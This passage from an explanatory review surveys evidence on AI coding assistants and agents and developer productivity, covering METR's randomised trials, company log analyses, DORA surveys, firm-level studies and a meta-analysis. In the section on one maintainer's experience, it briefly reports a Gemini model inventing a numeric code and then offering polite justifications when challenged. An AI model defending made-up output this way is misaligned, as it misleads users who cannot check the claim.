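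In the first phase, the median completion time was 30.7% shorter for participants with AI than for those without, and the estimated saving for regular users of such tools was 55.9%. The researchers describe these results as observational, so some of the difference may come from differences between the people who worked with AI and those who didn't. They also summarise a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank, in which about 100 participants solved short Python problems 42.3% faster with Copilot. The largest savings came on self-contained exercises, as in GitHub's experiments.

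### What company logs cannot show

Two companies that sell software for analysing developers' work published more worrying results. They used data from everyday programming, which experiments often lack, but could not isolate the effect of AI.

GitClear (2024) examined 153 million lines of code that developers changed between January 2020 and December 2023. Slashdot's *Does GitHub Copilot Improve Code Quality?* reported that GitClear found more copied code and more "churn", its term for lines that developers revise or remove within two weeks of writing them. GitClear took both trends as signs that code was becoming harder to maintain.

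GitClear compared code from different years, not developers with and without an assistant, so the pandemic, layoffs and changes in which projects the data covered could also have affected the trends. Attributing them to AI would require knowing which lines an assistant had written, or at least which developers had one.

Churn is also ambiguous, because a developer who rewrites a function the next day may be repairing a bad suggestion or improving a good first draft. In its quality trial, GitHub found that Copilot users made more commits and changed more lines, and it suggested that these users were refining their code. GitClear would count some of the same behaviour as churn. Each company chose the interpretation that suited its product, and line counts alone can't show which is right.

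Uplevel, the other company, compared about 800 developers at its customers and reported in 2024 that those with Copilot introduced 41% more bugs and did not complete pull requests significantly faster. This is a better comparison than GitClear's because it separates developers with access from those without. But the customers did not assign access at random. If they gave Copilot first to teams building new products, those teams might have had more bugs anyway.

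Having access to Copilot is also different from using it, as Microsoft's experiment showed. If only some of Uplevel's Copilot group used the tool, the comparison could understate its effect, whether good or bad. The 41% figure is a reason to study bugs in a randomised trial, but not an estimate of how many bugs Copilot causes.

### Delivery speed and stability

DORA, a Google research programme, surveys technology professionals every year about how their organisations build and release software. Its measures include throughput (roughly how quickly changes reach users) and stability (how rarely those changes cause failures or need urgent repairs).

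In DORA's survey for *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2024), a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5% drop in the throughput of software releases and a 7.2% drop in their stability. The same increase was also associated with 3.4% better code quality, 7.5% better documentation and 3.1% faster code review.

One possible reason, suggested by the analyst firm RedMonk (2024), is that companies had tried to speed up coding when other parts of the process were holding teams up. If a team writes code faster but still needs a week to test and approve each release, each release contains more changes. This makes it harder to test and, when it fails, harder to tell which change was responsible.

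The following year, DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) reversed the earlier finding on speed: organisations with more AI adoption had higher throughput, but still lower stability. Nearly 5,000 people took part in the survey (Salva, 2025, *How are developers using AI?*), and 90% of respondents used AI at work, for a median of two hours a day (RedMonk, 2025).

Throughput can rise while stability falls. Suppose a team releases 100 changes a month and 5 fail, then with AI it releases 120 and 9 fail. Throughput has risen by 20%, but the failure rate has risen from 5% to 7.5%, and the team has almost twice as many failures to deal with. Google Cloud attributed the continuing instability to weak safeguards, such as too little automated testing, which a larger volume of changes can expose.

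Google Cloud thought throughput had improved because people and teams were learning where AI was useful. DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that he expected speed to improve before stability because companies are always under pressure to move faster. Both explanations are plausible, but the tools had also improved between the surveys, and coding agents had begun to appear.

The surveys can't separate these causes, or show that AI affected delivery at all. Well-run organisations may release software faster and adopt AI sooner, and those that adopted it early in 2024 may have differed from those that used it heavily in 2025. The 2024 drop in throughput was also small, so its reversal is weak evidence of a major change. The link between AI and lower stability is more credible because it was larger than the throughput drop in 2024 and appeared again in 2025, though it could have causes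 other than AI.

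## METR's trials with experienced open-source developers, 2025–2026

METR timed experienced developers on real work, which they had chosen before they knew whether they could use AI for it. The company trials counted pull requests, which can rise without anyone getting more done, and most of the other timed experiments used exercises that researchers had written. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, tasks took longer with AI, although the developers believed it had saved them time. When METR ran a second trial later that year, so many developers objected to working without AI that METR did not trust the result.

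### Sixteen developers and a coin flip

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 16 developers of large open-source projects. On average, the projects were ten years old and had more than a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

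Each developer listed tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and broke up any that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. One task was to fix a function that split text into sentences but counted the extra exclamation marks in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as separate sentences. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin flip ruled out AI, and the fix took 24 minutes.

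METR randomised tasks rather than people, so nearly every developer could serve as their own comparison. With only 16 participants, a few fast programmers in one group could otherwise have decided the result. Because the tasks were fixed in advance, developers also couldn't look more productive by splitting the same work into more pull requests.

On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with completion, chat and an agent mode, usually with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, when these models were among the best available and coding assistants were turning into agents. When AI was not allowed, they could still search the web. Developers usually recorded their screens, and they reported how long each task took, including time spent on any changes a reviewer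 asked for.

### Slower with AI, but convinced of the opposite

Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. Becker and colleagues estimated that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with an interval from 2% to 39%, which means about 16% less output per hour. A simple comparison of average times gives 34% longer, but the 19% estimate adjusts for the fact that the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI were by chance slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts.

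Almost everyone had expected AI to save time. Becker and colleagues asked the developers to predict its effect before each task and to estimate its overall effect after the trial. They also asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict the result. The table converts the answers into the time a task would take with AI if it took 100 minutes without it.

| Source of the figure | Minutes with AI |
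|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The experts knew details of the study's design, and METR offered them money for accuracy. The developers were even better placed to judge, having each done eight or nine tasks with AI on average, but the experience hardly changed their estimates. Programmers do not always overestimate the gain from AI. Participants in the 2022 toy-server experiment guessed a smaller gain than Peng and colleagues measured.

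The evidence that developers overestimated their gain is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. At the low end of the confidence interval, AI added only 2% to the time tasks took. Even then, developers who thought they had saved 20% would have been wrong by more than 20 percentage points.

The developers were better at comparing tasks with one another than at estimating AI's overall effect. Their forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. Becker and colleagues found no slowdown on tasks where the developers had expected AI to save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown grew as the expected saving shrank. The developers seem to have known roughly where AI would help most, but to have overestimated its help on all kinds of tasks.

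### Why AI may have slowed them down

Becker and colleagues labelled what developers were doing in screen recordings of 74 tasks, to within about ten seconds. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it. One developer said he spent the waiting time on Twitter. Developers also spent time writing prompts and were idle slightly more often.

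Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five and against six, and could not tell for the other ten. The trial was too small to measure each cause separately, so they describe this part of the analysis as speculative.

One of the five likely causes of the slowdown is the developers' optimism about AI. Using AI was optional, so developers who cared only about speed and judged it correctly would have stopped whenever it slowed them down, and the worst result would have been no difference. But they used AI on about 84% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed.

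Another explanation is that the developers already knew the code well. AI slowed them more on kinds of task they had often done before and on tasks they could do from memory. They found AI more useful when the subject was new to them. One developer, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at points such as saving a commit) for the first time, thought the work would have taken three hours longer without AI. These developers had little need for what Barke and colleagues call exploration, the use of AI to find an approach.

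The size of the projects probably contributed to the slowdown. Developers reported that the AI made odd changes in unrelated parts of the code, which they then had to find and remove. The AI was also unreliable in general. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes Cursor generated, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to clean up AI code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the code away and solved the problem without AI.

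The last likely cause is knowledge that nobody had written down. One developer explained that a particular line had to stay because of an unusual backward-compatibility case. Maintainers remember such details but can't easily put them into a prompt, especially if they don't realise a detail will matter until the AI deletes the line.

Some developers may have accepted a loss of speed because the work felt easier. One said that tasks took less effort with AI, although another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. A preference for easier work does not explain why they thought working with AI was faster.

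Developers may also have done more work on each task. With AI, they wrote 47% more code for each hour they had expected a task to take, though this could be chance (p = 0.16). METR's Kwa (2026) later analysed the ten developers who had tasks both with and without AI, and found that they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed. Extra lines can mean a more thorough solution or a wordier version of the same one. Becker and colleagues found that developers who said AI had expanded their tasks slowed down less than the others, which is evidence against extra work as the cause of the slowdown. A manager who measured productivity by lines of code would probably have concluded that AI increased it, even though the work took longer.

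### The objections and how well they hold up

The trial included only 16 developers. Its estimate draws on 246 tasks, and 75% of the developers were slower with AI, so one or two unlucky people did not produce the result. But many tasks by the same person are weak evidence of how other people would fare. When Becker and colleagues used a method that accounts for the possibility of recruiting 16 different developers, the confidence interval became somewhat wider. The original interval started at a slowdown of only 2%, so a little widening would be enough to include no effect. The trial is good evidence that AI did not save such developers the 20% of their time they believed it had, but weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

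Developers reported their own times, but the lengths of the screen recordings gave a similar slowdown for the same tasks (25%, compared with 24% from the reported times). Excluding the few developers who left assigned tasks unfinished gives a slowdown of 21%. Becker and colleagues had to estimate the time spent on changes after review for tasks that nobody had reviewed by the end of the trial. Even extreme assumptions about that time gave slowdowns of 14% and 23%.

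The objection that the developers lacked practice is harder to settle. Almost all of them had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor before. METR trained each developer in a live half-hour call and sent some of them tips afterwards. Those who already knew Cursor were slowed about as much as those who did not, and leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference to the result. These checks suggest that the slowdown was not simply due to a lack of basic skills.

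METR's results can't show how hundreds of hours of practice with Cursor would affect developers' speed. In the original analysis, one developer had more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor and was about 25% faster with AI, which seemed to suggest that long practice helped. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down. Including both brings the estimated speedup for experienced users to roughly zero, but two people are far too few to support a conclusion either way.

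Becker and colleagues largely agree with the objection that the developers knew their code unusually well. They chose such people deliberately, because earlier research had often found larger gains for less experienced workers. They write that their results are consistent with large savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. Many programmers spend much of their time on code that someone else wrote, or that they last saw a year ago, so the 19% figure is a poor estimate for the profession. It does show that a saving measured on a toy server does not necessarily carry over to a maintainer's daily work.

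### What the trial was like for one maintainer

Domenic Denicola, one of the 16 developers, maintains jsdom, a project that imitates much of a web browser and that programmers often use for automated testing. He did 19 tasks over several weekends in March and April 2025, nine of them with AI. Two of those nine took much longer than he had estimated. Making a slow test run faster took 4 hours 7 minutes instead of 30 minutes, and writing a large batch of tests took 4 hours 20 minutes instead of an hour.

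He wondered whether he had been unlucky with the coin flip, since those tasks might have taken even longer without AI. But he had misjudged tasks in both directions, with and without AI. One repair without AI took 6 minutes instead of 20. He concluded that the average over many tasks was a better guide than his memory of the worst ones.

The batch of tests took time because Cursor's agent did not follow the project's conventions, such as linking each test to the bug it covered, even though neighbouring folders had plenty of examples. Denicola kept checking its work and rewriting his instructions until it produced three or four good tests in a row. Then the output would go wrong in some strange way, and he would have to restart the session and paste the instructions in again.

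In another task, Google's Gemini model kept adding a numeric code, 16, for a newer kind of style rule. The web standard gives such codes to older kinds of rule but not to this one. When Denicola objected, the model generated polite justifications for the made-up number. A programmer who did not know the standard might well have accepted them.

Denicola's account also helps to explain why AI could feel faster. He enjoyed treating repetitive work as a game in which the agent had to do as much as possible, and found this more engaging than typing similar code himself. Without AI, he worked undistracted on small tasks in code he knew. Knowing that someone might watch the screen recording helped him concentrate. If being recorded helped others concentrate too, the developers may have been unusually quick when they had no agent to wait for.

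Denicola thought that agent mode was easy to learn and that his inexperience had not been a major cause of the slowdown. But he had not written standing instructions for the agent about jsdom's conventions, because the effort did not seem worthwhile for nine tasks, though he expected it would be if he used agents every day at work. He also thought it would be more productive to write detailed descriptions of all nine tasks, run nine agents at once and review their work in turn, an approach the trial did not test.

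### The follow-up and the missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code were spreading among open-source developers. METR (2026) reports data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR now paid developers $50 an hour but again randomly assigned which tasks they could do with AI.

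In the table, a negative number means that tasks took less time with AI. Some accounts reverse the sign. Denicola's, for example, gives the first trial's interval as roughly −40% to −2%, even though tasks took longer with AI.

| Group | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
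| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither result from the second trial is statistically significant on its own. For the returning developers, the confidence interval runs from working 1.6 times as fast to working about 8% slower. The change from tasks taking 19% longer with AI to 18% shorter is still larger than chance would usually produce, but only some of the original developers returned, and they may have differed from those who didn't. The small gain among new developers is surprising because some of them worked on smaller projects, and working on large, mature projects was one suspected cause of the original slowdown.

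But METR thought both estimates were probably too low. The trial lost developers who refused to do half their work without AI, and it also missed some of the tasks where developers expected AI to help most. Participants could choose which tasks to submit, and 30 to 50% of them said they held some back because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that might take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

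The estimated time saving falls when developers keep back the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which would take 100 minutes without AI. AI makes no difference to eight of them and cuts the other two to 20 minutes each, so the total falls from 1,000 minutes to 840, a saving of 16%. If the developer keeps back those two tasks, the trial includes only the other eight and finds no saving. Randomisation cannot correct this, because it applies only to the tasks the developer submits.

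Some developers also failed to finish tasks after the coin flip had ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This, too, could make AI look less helpful than it was, because if developers abandon the longest tasks only when they have to work without AI, the remaining tasks without AI are easier.

The lower pay probably made refusals more common. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken, because they worked on something else while waiting. METR concluded that AI was probably saving developers more time in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much more. METR thought the missing developers and tasks were a minority, which limits the likely error, but the missing developers include the heaviest users of AI, who may be the most interesting group.

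Developers' refusal to work without AI in the second trial does not prove that it saves them time. It reflects the same kind of belief that was wrong in the first trial, where most developers kept using Cursor although it had slowed them down on average. However, developers in the first trial could tell fairly well which tasks AI would help with most, so the tasks withheld from the second trial were probably ones where AI really did help more than average, even if developers exaggerated the difference. METR's view that its estimates were too low is therefore convincing, but it does not justify replacing them with a particular higher number.

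Some posts nevertheless claimed that new research had shown an 18% productivity boost, citing the figure for returning developers. Bowley (2026) corrected them in *METR’s developer productivity research*. Anyone who quotes the 18% as a gain ignores its interval, METR's warning and the much smaller estimate for the 47 new developers.

METR considered assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. This would make it harder for developers to withhold particular tasks, but even more people would refuse to take part. METR also considered running shorter experiments with higher pay, and giving everyone the same task. Using the same task would prevent developers from choosing their own, but it would lose the realism that had set the first trial apart from earlier experiments.

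### Why people report a threefold gain in speed but less in value

Because trials had become difficult, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. Respondents reported a median gain of threefold in speed but only 1.4- to 2-fold in value, which the survey asked about in three differently worded questions. METR published the results in May.

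METR also asked about the gain in value in other years. The median respondent put it at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to what developers in the first trial believed at about that time, when they estimated a 20% saving in time, equivalent to working 1.25 times as fast. Both figures are self-reported estimates, so the survey does not confirm that the developers were right.

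METR found some signs of exaggeration. Seven respondents answered ten times or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply. The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month, which is consistent with the large gains respondents reported. METR considers the salary answer weak evidence, partly because an employee's extra output mainly benefits the employer.

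Even perfectly accurate respondents could give a higher figure for speed than for value. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day, half on documents and half on pull requests. At first, each document or pull request takes an hour, so the engineer produces four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request, while a document takes as long as before. With the same division of time, the engineer now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

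There are two ways to calculate the gain in speed. The work an engineer did in an eight-hour day before AI would now take six hours, a gain of 33%. The work the engineer now does in eight hours would have taken twelve without AI, a gain of 50%. The second figure is higher because it counts each extra pull request at the full time it would have taken without AI, although the engineer would not have chosen to write so many if they took that long. Under METR's simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between the two.

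The gap widens as AI gets better at some tasks than at others. In METR's second example, a document takes an hour with or without AI, while a pull request falls from five hours to one. The old work now gets done 1.67 times as fast and the new work 3 times as fast. If documents and pull requests are equally important and neither is much use without the other, the value of the engineer's work rises 2.24-fold under METR's formula. The engineer could truthfully report a threefold gain in speed while producing little more than twice the value, which is close to the pattern in the survey.

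The calculation assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly. The first trial gives reason to doubt this. Someone who overestimates AI's benefit may spend too much time on the tasks that seem to suit it, which could push the gain in value outside the predicted range.

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that someone does only because AI has made it quick. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand. The time saved looks enormous, but without AI the researcher would have skipped the dashboard, with almost no loss to the project.

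### Transcripts and comparisons between models

METR's transcript study had the same problem. It found that seven of METR's technical staff did their agent-assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster, based on 5,305 records of their Claude Code sessions from January 2026. METR had a language model estimate, from a summary of each session, how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts without AI. It compared this estimate with the time the person had spent, counting each ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message to the agent.

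The estimates of time without AI were probably too high. For the 34 sessions that staff also estimated, the model's figures were typically within a factor of two or three of theirs, but more often above than below. Staff also estimated smaller speed-ups for themselves than the calculated ones. In a sample of eight pull requests by one person, between three and four were work they would not have done without AI.

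The figures also leave out work done without the agent. If a researcher spends four hours coding four times as fast and another four in meetings, the day's work would once have taken 20 hours, so the overall gain is 2.5 times. METR therefore treats its results as a rough upper limit on how much more productive the seven people had become.

The person with the largest saving ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. This supports Denicola's guess that much of the benefit would come from running agents in parallel. It also suggests that trials where developers do one task at a time may underestimate what agents can save. But a sample of seven is too small to show that running more agents caused the difference, and some of the extra tasks may not have been worth much.

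By late 2026, METR was also using evidence from inside AI companies, as in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and testing an experiment in which nobody had to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly assigned participants to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active work to speed up the same program, which further trains an existing AI model. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast.

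Everyone had a capable model and the same task, so participants had no reason to refuse and no tasks to withhold. But the 1.8 figure measures only the advantage of one model over another on one research task, so it can't be compared with the 19% slowdown in the first trial. Estimating the gain over working without AI would take a series of such comparisons going back to when people would still agree to work without it.

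## Coding agents, code review and company output, 2025–2026

By 2026, a coding agent could write a whole change while the developer did something else. Companies that adopted agents produced considerably more code, but the amount of work they finished rose much less, if at all. Part of the reason seems to be that somebody has to check the agent's code.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose a team needs 100 hours to deliver a feature and spends 30 of them coding. The other 70 go on agreeing what to build, reviewing, testing and releasing it. If an assistant cuts coding time by 55.8%, as Copilot did in the toy-server experiment, coding takes about 13 hours and the feature takes about 83. That is about 17% less time per feature, so the team can deliver about 20% more features in the same time. Even if the tool did all the coding instantly, the feature would still take 70 hours, and output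 would rise by at most 43%.

The tool saves less time if it creates work for other people. If reviewers need ten more hours to check the assistant's code than to check a colleague's, the feature takes 93 hours instead of 83.

The sum also holds only if time saved at one stage of the work is useful at another. Suppose a team's senior engineers can review 20 pull requests a week, and the rest of the team, now using an agent, submits 25. Five are left over at the end of the first week and ten at the end of the second. The team will still finish only 20 a week until it changes how it reviews code.

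### More code at 718 firms

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) looked for this pattern in company records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The records cover about 300 million events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, including code changes, calendar entries and tasks in Jira, a task-tracking program.

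Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could use staggered difference-in-differences, comparing each adopting firm with firms that adopted later or not at all. They argue that a firm's adoption date depends largely on how long its security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take, and that this has little to do with how fast the firm is growing. That is plausible, although a firm that gets through legal approval quickly may also be better run in other ways.

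| Measure | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Finished work | small rise, not significant | small rise, not significant; more than 12% ruled out |

All three increases in code were statistically significant for agents, but only the increase in commits was significant for assistants. The figures are averages for whole firms, including engineers who never used the tool, so the effect on those who did was probably larger, as it was in the earlier company trials of Copilot.

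Chen and Stratton measured finished work by the number of Jira issues resolved (an issue is resolved once its code is in use) and the number of "epics", which are whole projects or features. Neither rose significantly. The data are still consistent with an increase of 5 or 10%, which would be worth a lot to most firms, but not with the 20% calculated above.

A slow review stage does not fully explain why code rose so much more than finished work. In the arithmetic, the team uses the time it saves to deliver more complete features, so code and features grow together. At these firms, however, engineers wrote more code for each issue they closed. To check whether the issues had become larger, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each would take an engineer, and the average predicted time did not change. Some of the extra code may have been waiting for review, and some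 may have been wordier or never used.

Jellyfish offered further explanations in a post about an early version of the study, which covered 500 companies. Engineers may have spent the time they saved on extra testing or repairing old code, which is useful but doesn't add features. Many companies were also cautious and used AI for low-risk maintenance instead of the features customers were waiting for. Either explanation could be right, though Jellyfish has a commercial interest in the diagnosis because it sells a product for finding bottlenecks.

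The way adoption is dated may also hide some of the benefit. In earlier work on Jellyfish's data, Chen and Stratton counted a firm as an adopter from the day it began using a business licence for Copilot or Cursor. Under such a definition, an engineer who had already spent a year pasting code into ChatGPT would count as working without AI until the firm began using its licence, which would make the effect of assistants in particular look too small.

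### Employment at the same firms

Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment that they could attribute to AI. They counted each firm's employees from LinkedIn profiles and its engineers from activity in Jellyfish. For coding agents, the estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment and 13.8% in engineering employment.

The first limit is tight, but engineers are only part of most firms' staff. The second is loose enough that a firm with 100 engineers could have lost 13 of them because of agents. The data also end in March 2026, about a year after agents became common, and firms may take longer than that to change how many people they employ.

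The method also cannot detect a change that affects all firms alike. If every software company hired fewer people because its managers expected AI to improve, adopters and non-adopters would shrink together, and the comparison would show no effect.

### Longer reviews or thinner ones

After firms in the study adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of code for revision. Agents therefore increased reviewers' workload, because there were more pull requests and each needed more attention. If a firm used to spend 100 hours a week reviewing 100 pull requests, and now has 123 that each take 10% longer, it needs about 135 hours.

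A company can also clear its queue of pull requests by reviewing less. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per person within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company nearly reached the target in the tenth month.

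The announcement itself changed little. A developer's pull requests rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with use, to about 1.5 times the earlier level after adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Because He and colleagues could not assign the tools at random, and early adopters were already far more productive than their coworkers, they compared each developer with his or her own past. They regard the size of the effect as uncertain.

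He and colleagues found little sign that the target for pull requests had led people to cut their work into smaller pieces. The pull requests got larger, and more of them contained features and bug fixes instead of routine changes. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. The gains were concentrated in newer parts of the company's software and barely present in the oldest. This fits METR's first trial, in which developers of large, mature projects were slower with AI.

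The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Within months, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than human reviewers did, and the humans increasingly approved changes without comment. Engineers did not have to undo or repair merged changes more often than before. This suggests that obvious faults did not become more common, but code that is hard to change can take years to cause problems.

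So the firms in Chen and Stratton's data took longer to review changes, while this company gave each change less human attention and merged many more changes. He and colleagues counted pull requests, not finished features, so their results don't show whether customers got twice as much. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and He and colleagues consider its gains an upper bound for the industry.

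Coding agents may not be the reason code reviews have become less thorough. Awan (2026) studied 669 developers in 103 GitHub projects before and after agents began contributing. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened in projects with no visible agent activity. Developers in the projects with agents wrote much longer pull request descriptions, did slightly more testing, and put as much effort into coding as before. The comparison is imperfect because developers can use AI without leaving a trace on GitHub.

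*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) suggests one reason agents' code might need more revision. In open-source projects that adopted agents, warnings from programs that scan code for likely faults rose by roughly 18%, and a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by 39%. Output rose substantially only where the agent was the first detectable AI tool in the project. Where developers already used an AI code editor, the gains were small or short-lived but the quality problems persisted, so a larger volume of code probably doesn't fully explain those problems.

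### From commits to releases on GitHub

In September 2026, MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reported that AI tools had raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. The figures come from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using public records and confidential Microsoft data on who used Copilot. This study is separate from Chen and Stratton's, which had a similar finding.

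They matched each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, who was less likely to be using AI in secret. The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, for code completion in 2022 and for agents that work alongside the developer in 2025. A release is a numbered version of a program published for others to use.

| Stage of the work | Completion | Agents |
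|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

The 180% and 30% are cumulative figures for developers who adopted every kind of tool, including agents that take a task and return a pull request on their own.

The percentages look so large partly because Demirer and colleagues calculated the percentage change for each developer and then took the mean. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, although their combined commits rise by only 11%. This raises the average because the least active quarter of developers gained most. Agents increased their commits by 217%, compared with 62% for the most active quarter, who do most of the work.

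People often start using a new tool just as they begin a busy spell, which would make any tool appear to raise output. To estimate the size of this bias, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect, while Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by 23% more commits. Some of that increase may come from Docker itself, so 23% is a cautious allowance for busy spells. Subtracting it would remove most of the measured effect of code completion but leave most of the effect of agents.

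The figure for releases is less reliable. It averages 20%, with an interval from about 15% to 25%, but it was 29% for people who adopted Claude Code and close to zero for those who adopted OpenAI's Codex or Copilot's agent mode. Demirer and colleagues also had to exclude developers with no releases in the weeks before adoption, because a percentage change from zero is undefined. This excluded more than four-fifths of the Claude Code adopters. The figure therefore omits anyone who published a first program thanks to AI, the kind of project Willison had described as his main benefit.

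Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. How much of a gain at one stage carries over to the next depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is zero, the inputs are needed in fixed proportions, such as one hour of review per pull request, and extra code is useless without extra review. If σ is above 1, more code can largely make up for limited human effort. They estimate σ at 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions.

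In the model, if the output of one stage grows by a factor *A* while human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here *θ* is the weight of the incoming work in the next stage's output, and *ρ* is −3 when σ is 0.25. If *θ* is set to one half for illustration, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21% and the following stage's by 9%. An unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 26%.

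The ceiling is this low because the model keeps human effort at each stage fixed, whereas a real team can move people from writing code to reviewing it. The 0.25 estimate is derived from the shrinking gains, so it describes the pattern but doesn't independently confirm that people are the bottleneck. Agents also tend to write wordier code than people, which alone would make lines of code grow faster than releases.

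Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new programs rose sharply after mid-2025 in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, slightly in Google's Play Store, and hardly at all on SourceForge, a site for open-source software. Total use of new programs in their first three months did not rise on any of the four, and a growing share of the programs had almost no users. The extra programs may be poor, or users may need longer to discover them.

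The 20% rise in releases that Demirer and colleagues found is larger than the 12% rise in finished work that Chen and Stratton rule out. The two results are compatible because Demirer and colleagues studied individuals who had chosen to use an agent on public projects, and excluded companies' private software, while Chen and Stratton averaged over entire firms. Both studies found smaller gains on measures closer to something a customer could use.

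### What pooling the studies adds

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 estimates from 14 studies of productivity published between 2022 and 2025. It found an average effect of g = 0.33, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58.

Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results vary, with a slight correction for small samples. It lets researchers combine studies that measured minutes with studies that counted commits. The same g can correspond to different percentage savings. If a task takes 100 minutes on average without AI and the standard deviation is 30 minutes, a g of 0.33 means a saving of 10 minutes. If the standard deviation is 60 minutes, it means a saving of 20. A g of 0.33 also means that the average developer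 with AI did better than about 63% of developers without it, assuming that results follow a bell curve.

| Setting | g | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiments | 0.73 | Yes |
| Companies | 0.19 | No |
| Open-source projects | 0.01 | No |

The setting accounted for about 36% of the variation between results. Short, self-contained exercises produced the large gains, which is consistent with the toy server result. Only three studies took place in companies and four in open-source projects, so the estimates in the last two rows are too uncertain to show that AI made no difference there.

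The average of 0.33 is not a good prediction for any particular team, because almost all the variation between the studies reflected real differences in effect rather than chance. Given the spread that Maier and colleagues report, the true effect in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 (a substantial loss) to about 1.3 (a very large gain). Studies with a lower risk of bias had a smaller average effect, 0.08 compared with 0.50, though this difference could be due to chance.

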